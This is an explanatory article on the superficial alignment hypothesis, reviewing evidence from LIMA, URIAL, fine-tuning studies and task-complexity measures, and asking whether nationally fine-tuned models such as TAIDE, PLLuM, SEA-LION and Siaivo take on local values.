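# The superficial alignment hypothesis and the cultural values of nationally fine-tuned language models

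## What is the superficial alignment hypothesis, and why does it matter for national models?

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, acquires nearly all of its knowledge and skill in the first and largest stage of training, and that later stages mostly determine the manner of its replies. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) gave the hypothesis its name and usual wording. The paper was about chat assistants in general, but the hypothesis is also relevant to national models. Governments have begun to take language models released by foreign companies, train them further at home, and present the results as having the nation's own culture and values.

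Taiwan did this very fast. On 19 April 2024 the American company Meta released Llama 3, an open model, meaning that anyone may download its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and train them further. Taiwan's state programme, the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine or TAIDE, had already built two models on Llama 2. According to *TAIDE has achieved success in one year* (2024), an article by NCHC, the national computing centre that takes part in the programme, the team finished a Llama 3 version in four days. The National Science and Technology Council released it on 29 April, and Taipei Times (2024) reported that the model was "embedded with Taiwanese cultural values". In slides on a government website, TAIDE lists Taiwanese values among its training goals, alongside Taiwanese vocabulary, knowledge and culture, and labels one item "Taiwan value alignment". Four days is clearly enough to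 train a model on data that a team has already gathered, but it is less obvious whether that is enough to give the model different values.

Poland spent longer on its national models, but they are also built on foreign ones. The Minister of Digital Affairs put 14.5 million złoty into the PLLuM family of Polish models, according to CYFRAGOVPL's *PLLuM-12B-chat-2412* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. CYFRAGOVPL lists Mistral-Nemo-Base-2407, from the French company Mistral, as the base for the version with 12 billion parameters (weights). An 8-billion version starts from Meta's Llama 3.1. The news service Science in Poland described the training data as an "overlay" on the model and quoted a speaker who called the Polish collections a kind of "Polish hat". The comparison fits the problem, which is that adding Polish data may leave the underlying model unchanged.

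A third case is Singapore's national programme, which makes models called SEA-LION for the whole of Southeast Asia. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* describes a recent version that starts from Qwen3.6-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and adds only post-training. All of these are national derivatives, models made for one country or region by further training a foreign open model.

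### What each stage of training does

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The developer shows the model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and code, and adjusts the weights so that it gets better at predicting each token from those before it. Training lowers the sum of −log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) over all positions t in the text. Nobody marks which passages are true or decent. The model picks up grammar, facts and the opinions people express in the text because they all help with prediction. This is why governments worry about the make-up of the text. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) puts the English share of the training data of GPT-3 and Llama 3 at roughly 92 to 95 per cent.

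Pretraining produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. If a user types a question, a base model may well answer it, but it may also write more questions, as if the first had come from an exam paper. Post-training, which is all the training that follows, turns the base model into an assistant.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first part of post-training. The model is trained on prompts paired with the responses it should give. It still learns to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but the loss is normally calculated only on the response. The Polish team used around 40,000 prompt and response pairs written by hand, some 50,000 converted from Polish text collections, and about 10,000 generated by other strong language models. When a foreign model generates some of the examples, the local model can pick up its tendencies in judgement.

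The next stage is preference optimisation, which uses comparisons consisting of a prompt, two or more responses, and a judgement about which is better. Some developers train a separate reward model on these judgements, then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores. Others train the language model on the comparisons directly. Both methods make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. For PLLuM, a demographically diverse team of annotators assessed the responses by hand, and CYFRAGOVPL says they aimed for balance and safety as well as correctness, above all on controversial topics. This is a likely place for Polish values to enter the model on purpose, if they do so anywhere, because an annotator who prefers one answer about abortion or the Church to another is expressing a value, whether or not the guidelines use that word.

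Before post-training, many developers of national derivatives do continued pretraining, which is more next-token prediction on new text, typically in the national language. It can add vocabulary and facts that the foreign developer's data lacked. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* describes how an earlier SEA-LION, built on Google's Gemma 3, used a broad body of text for continued pretraining and smaller, skill-oriented data for post-training. Continued pretraining can produce large gains. Speech AI Research Center's *SARC-Taigi-LLM-27b* reports that it raised a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model's score from 80 to 88 per cent on 1,000 reading-comprehension questions in Taigi, a language of Taiwan, and a 27-billion-parameter model's score from 86 to 92 per cent. These scores measure understanding of the language, not values.

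Developers use labels for training stages inconsistently. Computer Weekly reports that AI Singapore gave an earlier Qwen-based model "advanced post-training" on over 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text. The PLLuM team used a similar amount of Polish text, about 150 billion tokens, but calls this continued pretraining. Who shapes a model's values depends on the kind of data and the training objective, and the name of the stage can mislead.

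LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a way to carry out any of this further training with fewer adjustable numbers. Full fine-tuning may change every weight in the model, whereas LoRA freezes the original weight matrix W and learns a small correction to it, so that the model computes with W + BA, where B has only r columns and A only r rows. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and r = 16, the correction has 131,072 adjustable numbers against almost 16.8 million in W, which is under one per cent. A small team can therefore adapt a large model on modest hardware. Speech AI Research Center, for example, made *SARC-Taigi-LLM-12b-GGUF* with QLoRA, a variant that also stores the frozen weights in compressed form. A change to so few numbers is not necessarily shallow, because the correction acts on every token that the model processes.

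National models that look similar can inherit different training, because their developers start from different kinds of model. The Taigi team started from the version of Gemma 3 that Google had already turned into an assistant, so their Taiwanese training sits on top of Google's post-training. The Polish team built the 12-billion-parameter PLLuM model from a Mistral base model, so they had no assistant training from Mistral to overwrite.

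### The hypothesis in its original wording

Zhou and colleagues define the superficial alignment hypothesis as the claim that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment (their word for post-training) teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

The key word is "subdistribution". A base model has learned a very wide distribution of ways a text might continue. It could follow a question about a leaking tap with a plumber's patient reply, a joke, a sales pitch or a quarrel between strangers. If the hypothesis is right, post-training narrows this distribution to the part in which a helpful assistant answers, without having to teach the model anything about taps.

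"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" reasons that if alignment is largely a matter of learning style, then tuning a pretrained model "with a rather small set of examples" should be sufficient, and tests this with 1,000 examples. This makes the hypothesis attractive to a small country, which cannot pay for its own pretraining run but can pay people to write a few thousand good answers.

The definition covers knowledge, capabilities and formats, but doesn't mention values. Zhou and colleagues supported the hypothesis with evidence about whether people liked the responses. The closest they came to values was 13 training examples in which the assistant refuses all or part of a harmful request and explains why. Claiming that a model's values come from pretraining, or that a thousand examples can reset them, extends the hypothesis beyond its original definition.

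The extension may still be right, but it needs its own argument, because values don't fit neatly into the categories of knowledge, capability and format. Knowing that most people in a country disapprove of divorce is knowledge, and being able to write a convincing speech against divorce is a capability. Disapproving of divorce when a user asks for advice is neither, and it isn't obviously a format, although one could describe it as a choice among answers the model could already give.

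Continued pretraining makes the hypothesis even harder to apply to national models. Zhou and colleagues divide training into two stages, unsupervised pretraining and then alignment. By that division, a Polish or Taiwanese team that trains a model on billions of tokens of national text is doing at least some pretraining. If the model then holds local values, that would be compatible with the hypothesis but would provide little evidence about whether a small set of examples could have done the same. A cleaner test would use a derivative that had only post-training, on a modest amount of data.

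### Value defaults and steerability

People can mean two different things when they say a model "has" certain values, and much of the disagreement about national models comes from confusing the two.

If a user asks a model "Is it wrong for an unmarried couple to live together?" with no other context, it might reply that this is for the couple to decide. If the user first tells it to answer as a person from Indonesia, the same model, with the same weights, might reply that it is wrong and that the couple should marry first. (Both replies are invented for illustration.) The first reply is the model's value default, the position it takes when nobody has told it whose view to give. Steerability is how far a prompt, or another intervention while the model is running, can move it away from that default.

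Let p(a | q) be the probability that the model gives answer a to question q, and p(a | q, c) the probability when the prompt also names country c. The value default is p(a | q), and steerability is how far p(a | q, c) can move from it. A model can have a thoroughly American default and high steerability, in which case it can already give passable Indonesian answers but does so only when a user asks for them.

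Governments care about a model's default answers because citizens do not state their nationality before asking a question. A pupil in Kyiv who asks about the war will not begin by telling the model to answer as a Ukrainian. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Siaivo*, a page about the public vote on the name of the country's national model, links to an interview with the minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, under the headline "Ukraine's LLM will definitely know whose Crimea it is". In Fakty's *Украина создает собственную языковую модель ИИ* (2026), Danylo Tsvok, then head of artificial intelligence at the ministry, says that one reason for building the model is to get correct answers about Ukrainian history, the war and the occupied territories. The status of Crimea is more a legal and historical matter than a value of the kind that surveys ask about, but the demand is still that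 the model give the right answer when the user has named no country.

Siaivo, another national derivative, is based on Gemma 3, and the ministry plans to open it to the public in January 2027, according to Minfin's *Украина готовит собственный аналог ChatGPT* (2026). Until then, the public cannot ask it the Crimea question or harder ones.

### What a country controls when it controls the last stage

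In Taiwan News, Huang Han-hsuan of Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, warns that a society without its own AI capabilities could hand control of its "brain" to outsiders. In the same article, an official of the science council explains that Taiwan builds on overseas technology and adds local data. Meta, Google, Mistral or Alibaba chose the pretraining text and paid for the computing, and the national team supplies what comes afterwards. The practical question is whether this gives the team control of the values that citizens encounter when they use the model.

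Digital State UA's *Ukraine Moves Toward a Sovereign AI Model* describes sovereignty in AI as control over data, the ability to run services without foreign infrastructure, and the use of AI across the state under Ukrainian jurisdiction. A government that holds a copy of the weights on its own servers can have all of this even if local training doesn't change the opinions the model got from its foreign developer. Whether local training also gives the government control over the model's values is a separate, empirical question.

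Officials and developers make the further claim far more often than they test it. Lviv Polytechnic calls Lapa, a Ukrainian model that is also based on Gemma according to Odessa Journal, "aligned with national values". Chae and colleagues' working definition of a "sovereign" language model requires training data sourced or curated locally to reflect the country's languages, culture and values. That requirement covers the training data but not the model's output. When Chae and colleagues gave ten models exam questions about each country's society, history and language, the local models often did worse than foreign ones. Typhoon, a Thai derivative of Llama 3, scored about 27 percentage points below OpenAI's GPT-4o on the Thai questions. Typhoon was at a disadvantage because it has only 8 billion parameters, and the questions test knowledge, so a model could fail them and still reflect its users'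 outlook. But the result is a reason not to infer a model's character from its makers' nationality.

Singapore's models make the stakes more concrete. *SEA-LION* (2025) introduced one model built on Llama and another on Gemma, both American, while the later versions built on Qwen have a Chinese base. If the last stage of training determines a model's default values, models from the same programme with the same local training should answer questions about marriage or authority in much the same way, whichever base they use. If those defaults come from the base model, a user in Jakarta will get a somewhat different moral outlook each time AI Singapore changes supplier, and won't be able to tell from the product's name.

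## How well does the hypothesis hold for skills and style?

Researchers have tested the superficial alignment hypothesis more directly on skills and style than on values. It holds up well for style, since a hundred examples, or even a well-written prompt, can give a base model much of an assistant's manner. Skills are harder to judge, partly because researchers disagree about what it means for a model to "already have" a skill that it can't yet use reliably.

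### The LIMA experiment

Zhou and colleagues made LIMA by fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's original LLaMA, a base model, on 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses, without preference optimisation. They took 750 of the pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote another 200 themselves, and adapted the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the responses had a consistent, helpful tone. The set totalled about 750,000 tokens, roughly the length of half a dozen novels.

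Crowd workers compared LIMA's responses to 300 test prompts with those of five other models. They judged LIMA's response equal to or better than that of GPT-4, the state of the art at the time (April 2023), in 43 per cent of cases. The figure was 58 per cent against Google's Bard and 65 per cent against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. LIMA also did better than the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Workers preferred GPT-4's response in the other 57 per cent of cases, but LIMA's result is still striking for so little training.

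Zhou and colleagues also varied the training data, using a smaller LLaMA and asking ChatGPT to grade helpfulness from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the grade by half a point. Varied questions from Stack Exchange worked better than wikiHow articles, which all answer "how to" questions, though they concede that the two sites differ in other ways. Adding more examples of the same kind did not raise the grade, even when the training set grew 16-fold.

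Some of the best evidence for the hypothesis comes from conversation. LIMA's 1,000 examples each had a single question and answer, and the model lost track of the conversation within three exchanges in 6 out of 10 tests. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues and trained again from the base model, the share of excellent replies rose from 45 to 76 per cent. A model probably could not learn to hold a conversation from 30 examples, so most of that ability must have come from pretraining.

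The weak point is the measurement, because the main comparison counts a response as good if a person or another model likes it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that such ratings can mislead. They fine-tuned open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's outputs, and crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the best model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's own. But on standard tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. The imitation models had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and raters without expertise or much time could easily miss the errors.

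Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the base model matters far more than the fine-tuning data, which is close to what Zhou and colleagues believe. But they reached that conclusion by showing that preference ratings, the main evidence for LIMA, can't be used to distinguish a capable model from one that only sounds plausible, which weakens the case for the hypothesis. They also found that narrow training could raise accuracy where broad imitation couldn't. When they trained on about 6,000 synthetic examples in the style of one factual quiz, accuracy on that quiz rose quickly towards ChatGPT's level.

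Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, ran a similar test on LIMA's own data. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7 per cent of the test problems and the maths copy 46.5 per cent. They then asked GPT-4o to compare the two copies' answers, using the comparison prompt from the LIMA paper. It preferred the LIMA copy, which was much worse at maths, 84.4 per cent of the time and the maths copy 0.24 per cent of the time. On questions that require chaining two facts together, GPT-4o did favour the more accurate copy, by 57 per cent to 20, but one can't know in advance when its preference will be wrong.

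### Turning a base model into an assistant with a prompt

LIMA's results show that a little fine-tuning can produce pleasing responses, but they don't show what the fine-tuning changed. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for the change token by token. They had an aligned model (one that has had post-training) answer a question, taking the most probable token at each step. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and the response so far, and checked where the aligned model's next token ranked among the base model's predictions. They called the position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

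For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, 77.7 per cent of positions were unshifted over 1,000 examples, and 92.2 per cent were unshifted or marginal. Two other pairs of models had similarly few shifted positions, between 5 and 7 per cent. The tokens that shifted most were words like "However", "Here", "Thank", "sorry" and "cannot", which organise a response, make it polite or introduce a refusal. Words that carry facts mostly did not shift. In an example about a dog breed, the base model ranked the key word "Chihuahua" first. The differences shrank as a response went on.

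These percentages may understate how much alignment changes a model. At every position, the base model is given the aligned model's reply so far, and continuing an assistant's reply is much easier than beginning one. On its own, the base model might have produced a different reply after the first few words. Counting tokens also gives each of them the same weight. "Cannot" is a single token, but it can determine whether a user gets a page of instructions or a refusal, so a change to 5 per cent of the tokens could be a large change in the model's behaviour.

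Lin and colleagues' second experiment avoids the first of these problems, because the base model writes the whole response. They wrote a fixed prompt, URIAL, with general instructions and three sample questions and answers in ChatGPT's style. One sample question is about the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and its answer offers sympathy, an explanation of the ethical problem and a better suggestion. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long, and the model's weights don't change.

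OpenAI's models scored the responses to 1,000 instructions from 1 to 5. With URIAL, the Mistral 7B base model averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for Mistral's official fine-tuned version, and the Llama 2 70B base model averaged 4.74, compared with 4.67 for the official chat model. The weaker Llama 2 7B base model averaged 4.33 with URIAL, slightly below its chat model's 4.47, but its safety score rose from 1.57 with a bare template to 4.29. Lin and colleagues say that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need fine-tuning.

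URIAL did less well on a test that Lin and colleagues hadn't designed. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tried the prompt on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of ten. Base models with URIAL mostly trailed the official assistants, and the gap was much wider on the second turn. The base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI gave the team special access to, scored 7.96 on the first turn and 5.04 on the second, while the finished GPT-4 scored 8.96 and 9.03. The wider gap is partly because URIAL contains no follow-up questions. When Zhao and colleagues added a second turn to its examples, Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the official assistant's 7.73.

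They also found that some of URIAL's success came from how Lin and colleagues sampled the text. With the same settings (always take the most probable token, and penalise repetition), the Mistral 7B base model scored 6.61 with no examples and 7.00 with the full prompt. This weakens the case for the prompt but arguably strengthens the hypothesis, because the base model could already follow instructions fairly well without being shown how. With more random sampling, the base model's responses got much worse, while the fine-tuned model's hardly changed. This suggests that fine-tuning works partly by moving probability away from the poor continuations that a base model would sometimes pick. That fits Zhou and colleagues' idea of selecting a "subdistribution", and it explains why a finished assistant is more dependable than a prompted base model.

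Zhao and colleagues then compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples, from 3 to 4,000. With good data, the two methods scored nearly the same on the first turn of a conversation, but fine-tuning was clearly better on the second. Adding more examples to the prompt stopped helping after 10 to 30.

### Where more training keeps helping

If a model only has to learn a format, its scores should level off after a small number of examples. Raghavendra and colleagues tested this on maths, coding, instruction following and questions that require several steps of reasoning. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on increasing amounts of data, up to 10,000 examples where a dataset was large enough. Scores kept rising, roughly as a power law:

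P ∝ D^(1/b)

Here P is the model's accuracy, D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 5, for instance, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by 10^(1/5), or about 1.6. Each further gain requires more data than the one before, and the law must eventually fail because accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent. Still, no model's accuracy levelled off at the few hundred examples that a strict reading of the hypothesis would suggest.

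To find out what the extra examples were improving, they collected the wrong answers from Llama 3 8B after 0, 100, 1,000 and all of the training examples, and had GPT-4o label the errors. Formatting errors fell steeply after 100 examples and then barely changed, whereas reasoning errors kept falling. This is good evidence that style and skill improve at different speeds. The accompanying statistics are less convincing, because in maths the total number of mistakes correlated almost as strongly with formatting errors (r² = 0.93) as with reasoning errors (r² = 0.98), and these figures apparently come from just four versions of the model.

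Raghavendra and colleagues also argue that post-training makes a model better at absorbing new knowledge. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training cutoff, including some that needed a second step, such as naming the father of the singer with the most streamed song of 2023. They compared the base model with a copy first fine-tuned on multi-step questions about older facts. After both had trained on the new events, the base model answered 37 per cent of the two-step questions and the fine-tuned copy 55 per cent. But the base model had started at 12 per cent and the fine-tuned copy at 27, so the two gained about the same amount. The fine-tuned copy had a much larger lead when the researchers put the event in the prompt, with 71 per cent against the base model's 34. It was better at using a fact it had been given, a skill it had learned after pretraining.

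These results are compatible with a moderate version of the hypothesis. A few thousand maths problems are a tiny amount of data compared with pretraining, and in these experiments the better base models stayed ahead at every amount of fine-tuning. But the results rule out the stronger claim that a few examples are enough to bring out everything a model learned in pretraining.

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the superficial part of post-training from the rest. A language model processes text through many layers to produce an internal state h, and a final matrix W turns h into a score for each possible next token. Chen and colleagues froze everything in a base model except this last step, which they changed from Wh to (W + ΔW)h. They then trained ΔW to bring the base model's next-token probabilities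 as close as possible to the aligned model's. Because the earlier layers are frozen, the base model processes text exactly as before, and only its choice of words can change. Chen and colleagues call whatever it gains in this way superficial knowledge.

The table gives their results for Llama 2 7B. AdvBench is a set of harmful requests, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model gives true and informative answers instead of repeating common falsehoods.

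| Version of Llama 2 7B | Maths problems solved (GSM) | Harmful responses (AdvBench) | True and informative answers (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 66% | 34% |
| Base model with the URIAL prompt | 4.9% | 7% | 41% |
| Base model fine-tuned on LIMA's data | 5.8% | 84% | 42% |
| Base model with a new final step | 14.0% | 0% | 66% |
| Official chat model | 23.0% | 0% | 68% |

Changing the final step completely stopped both the harmful responses and the toxic language. It recovered on average 58 per cent of the improvement from full post-training in maths, and 78 per cent on TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA gap is small for the 7B model but wider for the 13B one, which reached 55 per cent against the chat model's 71. In maths, the modified base model had learned to lay out a solution but not to add reliably. In one problem, it set out the steps as neatly as the chat model and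 calculated the three subtotals correctly, but then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat model got the correct total, $694.

The comparison with URIAL and LIMA is a little unfair to those methods, because Chen and colleagues trained the new final step on questions from the same four datasets they used for testing. The safety result is still strong. The team also transferred a similar correction from the 7B model to the 13B model, where it cut harmful responses from 80 per cent to zero. A behaviour that transfers so easily between models probably doesn't depend much on how either model reasons.

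### Measuring superficiality in bits

By 2025 people were using "superficial" to mean that a model needed few examples, few changed parameters, or only a prompt. Critics added other readings, such as "saturates quickly" or "only needs a new final layer". In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) proposed a single measure for all of these, the amount of information that must be added to a model for it to perform a task well.

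The definition starts with a task T, which consists of possible inputs, possible outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a scoring function. For school maths, the inputs are word problems and the scoring function gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program P, which is simply a string of bits that a computer can run, has a score on T equal to its average result over the distribution of inputs. The complexity of the task at performance level δ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

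C(T at δ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T ≥ δ }

For school maths at 90 per cent accuracy this is presumably enormous, because the program has to contain everything needed to understand English, plan a solution and calculate. Now suppose the program can also read the weights θ of a language model, and that the weights don't count towards its length:

C(T at δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T, given θ, ≥ δ }

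With access to the model's weights, the program only has to contain what the weights lack, or what it takes to get the skill out of them. The difference between the program's length without the weights and its length with them is the information the model holds about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many tasks of practical interest need a long program without the weights but only a short one with them.

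Fine-tuning examples, adapters and prompts all count as programs under this definition. For a set of fine-tuning examples, the program contains the examples in compressed form, plus a short script that unpacks them, trains the model on them and then answers the test questions. The model itself compresses the examples, so a token to which it assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. Examples to which the model already assigns high probability therefore add very little to the program's length.

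With an adapter such as LoRA, the program instead stores the trained numbers directly, normally at 16 bits each. The rank-16 LoRA correction in the earlier example takes about 262 kilobytes for just one matrix. A prompt is usually the shortest program, because it needs only a few compressed examples and a script that places them before each question.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured such programs on three open models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, starting from the checkpoint at the end of the first training stage. They used GSM8K for maths, English-to-French translation, and IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as "use only lowercase". Very short programs improved performance considerably. None of the three models scored above 30 per cent on GSM8K unaided, but a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought Olmo3 32B to 72.2 per cent.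 A 151-kilobyte program brought it to 78.4 per cent. Prompts gave the best results among the very shortest programs, sets of training examples did best at medium lengths, and adapters appeared only among the longest.

Getting the best score out of a pretrained model took a much longer program. On GSM8K, SmolLM3 levelled off only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, as large as the model itself. Olmo3 7B needed about 0.6 megabytes for maths and 3 megabytes for instruction following. For the post-trained versions of both models, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits, or little more than a kilobyte, made almost no difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes high performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach.

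That conclusion needs two qualifications. First, both models' developers had included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in post-training, so a short program might only have to elicit skills the models had already been trained in. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge this and ran further tests on translation and a logical inference task. Second, post-training raised the best score, from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent for SmolLM3 in maths. Some of that gain may come from the trillions of further tokens SmolLM3 was trained on between the end of its first training stage and the start of post-training. Either way, the later training seems to have improved the model's skill as well as shortening the program needed to elicit it.

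### What the formula settles, and what it leaves open

Performance does keep improving with more examples, as Raghavendra and colleagues found, because a higher δ generally needs a longer program. Their objection holds against the view that a few examples will saturate a task, but the new definition doesn't imply this. A model can reach 72 per cent with half a kilobyte and still need far more information to reach 95 per cent. Whether to call the skill superficial is then a matter of taste.

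The reply to Chen and colleagues is more critical. Vergara-Browne and colleagues retrained only the final layer of Olmo3 7B and found that the resulting programs were neither short nor accurate compared with the alternatives. This is unsurprising given the size of a final layer. In Llama 2 7B, the final matrix has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, so a full correction to it contains about 131 million numbers. Such a correction can carry far more information than a prompt of a few hundred words, even though it changes only one layer and the prompt affects all of them. If superficial means "needs little information", then failing to fix arithmetic through the final layer shows a limit of changing that layer, but doesn't show that arithmetic needs a lot of new information.

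This clarification is useful, but it makes the hypothesis much easier to satisfy. Zhou and colleagues' version was vague, but it seemed to be about all of post-training. The 2026 version requires only that short programs exist for many tasks, and it leaves "short" undefined. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say they see no principled way to choose a length and a score that would together count as superficial, so they report the whole curve. Two people can therefore look at the same curve and still disagree about whether the hypothesis is true.

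The measurements are also only upper bounds, because no procedure can compute the true shortest length. Each figure is the length of the shortest program found so far. A short program proves that little information is enough, but failing to find one does not prove that more is needed, because a shorter one may exist. No one can yet estimate how long the program would have to be without a model, so the total information that a model holds about a task remains unmeasured.

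These lengths could mislead a small team in particular about what it costs to adapt a model, because they measure only the finished program and not the work of finding it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained their adapters on full datasets, including 395,000 examples for maths, but counted only the resulting weights. An adapter of a few hundred kilobytes may therefore depend on a very large and expensive dataset.

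Length also doesn't directly show whether training drew out an old skill or taught a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that accuracy can improve with more data in both cases. It proposes a related measure, in bits, of how much task-relevant information training stores in the weights, but its analysis of what the measure indicates is so far mostly limited to toy models. All of these methods also need a scoring function, which is easy to write for a maths problem with one right answer but much harder for a question about divorce or authority.

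## What does the hypothesis predict about values?

The prediction depends on where values fit in Zhou and colleagues' definition. If a model's opinions are part of the "knowledge and capabilities" it gains in pretraining, a local team can change how the model talks but not its opinions by much. If opinions are part of the "subdistribution" that alignment selects, a thousand good examples might be enough to change them.

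Suppose a Polish team fine-tunes an American model that tends to say divorce is a private matter. On the tone-only reading of the hypothesis, the training would change only tone and format. The model would give the same opinion in better Polish, perhaps with a reference to Polish law, so its default values on divorce would still be foreign.

On the selection reading, fine-tuning brings forward another persona, a consistent character with traits and values that the model can simulate. Pretraining text includes many people who disapprove of divorce, so a base model can already write as one of them. Fine-tuning makes such a character the default speaker. This change takes little training, and users can still prompt the model to write as the old character.

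On the rewriting reading, training changes the opinions themselves. The character who used to call divorce a private matter now disapproves of it, and prompting the model for that character no longer produces the old answer. This reading fits the hypothesis least well, but it is plausible. Raghavendra and colleagues showed that models can learn new facts after pretraining and reason with them, and opinions may be no harder to change than facts.

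### Opposite advice from the same hypothesis

A government that accepts the tone-only reading should fund pretraining, or at least a very large body of local text. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025) reach roughly this conclusion about India in *Fluent but Foreign*. They placed six models made for Indian languages and six global models on a map of national values, based on ten questions from the World Values Survey, which is repeated in many countries. Without special prompting, every Indian model was further from India on the map than the United States was. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of culturally grounded data, especially for pretraining.

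One of their examples, from a different survey, is about military rule. Thirty per cent of Indian respondents called it a very good way to govern, compared with 4 per cent of Americans. Sarvam-M, an Indian model built on one of Mistral's, put 98 per cent of its probability on "very bad", which only 17 per cent of Indians chose. Local training clearly hadn't produced a local default here. But only 63 per cent of Americans chose "very bad", so the model's answer doesn't match American opinion well either. It could just as easily come from post-training as from the pretraining text.

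If fine-tuning selects a persona, the government could save money by using a few thousand well-written answers, or perhaps a standing instruction in the prompt. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) presents cultural prompting, which tells the model what culture to answer from, as a simple solution. It describes pretraining for a single culture as costly, with limited results in Sweden and Japan. *Lens* (2024) uses the superficial alignment hypothesis to make a similar argument about languages. It suggests that pretraining has already supplied most of the knowledge, and that English-heavy post-training confines other languages to formats that suit English. However, its evidence covers multilingual skill, not opinions.

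A government that chooses wrongly between pretraining and fine-tuning either pays for pretraining it didn't need or releases a model that produces text in the national language but still reflects foreign opinions. If fine-tuning changes the opinions a model expresses, it is still worth paying for, but the team may need examples on every subject it cares about.

### A toy model with two personas

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, express the idea of a repertoire mathematically. They treat a pretrained model as a mixture of speakers. It is as if the model first drew a speaker z, with particular beliefs, emotions and goals, from those that the context c makes likely, and then wrote what that speaker would say. The probability of an utterance u is then

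p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

With a few distinct personas and one yes-or-no question, the integral becomes a weighted sum:

P(agree) = Σ (weight of persona k) × P(agree | persona k)

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Persona A agrees that divorce is a private matter with probability 0.8, and persona B with probability 0.3. Before local training their weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so by default the model agrees with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75.

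The default falls to 0.40 if training changes the weights to 0.2 and 0.8, or if it keeps the weights the same and lowers A's probability of agreeing to about 0.41. A survey of the default can't distinguish these two models. But if a user's prompt elicits persona A, the first model agrees with probability 0.80 and the second with probability of about 0.41. Training that changed only the tone would leave the default at 0.75.

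The toy model also helps to explain why selection should take few examples. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, discuss the view that fine-tuning resembles conditioning a probability distribution, where each training example is evidence about who is speaking. Suppose an example shows the assistant disagreeing with the statement about divorce. B would do that with probability 0.7 and A with probability 0.2, so the example multiplies the odds of B against A by 3.5. The odds start at 1 to 9. After three such examples they are nearly 5 to 1, and the default probability of agreeing with the statement has dropped to about 0.39.

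Real training doesn't follow Bayes' rule this neatly. Marks and colleagues call the view somewhat too strong, partly because post-trained models contain a few internal features that their base models lack. But if training works roughly by selection, the amount of data needed to fine-tune a model for a country should depend mostly on how clearly the examples identify the speaker, and much less on how many subjects they cover.

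### How much information does it take to answer like a country?

Another way to think about selection is task complexity, the length of the shortest program that gets a given score out of a model. Suppose the task is to answer value questions as people in a given country would, and the score is how closely the model's answers match the distribution of theirs. If the model already contains that information, the program needs to do little more than name the country. The instruction "Answer as a typical person from Indonesia." has 42 characters, or 336 bits before compression. That is less than a tenth as long as the program with which Olmo3 32B solved most of its school maths problems. This application to values is an inference, since Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not test value questions.

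The instruction may also be too crude. Kang and colleagues point out that a few demographic traits can describe many different people, so a good program would have to bring out the range of Indonesian opinion rather than a single stereotype.

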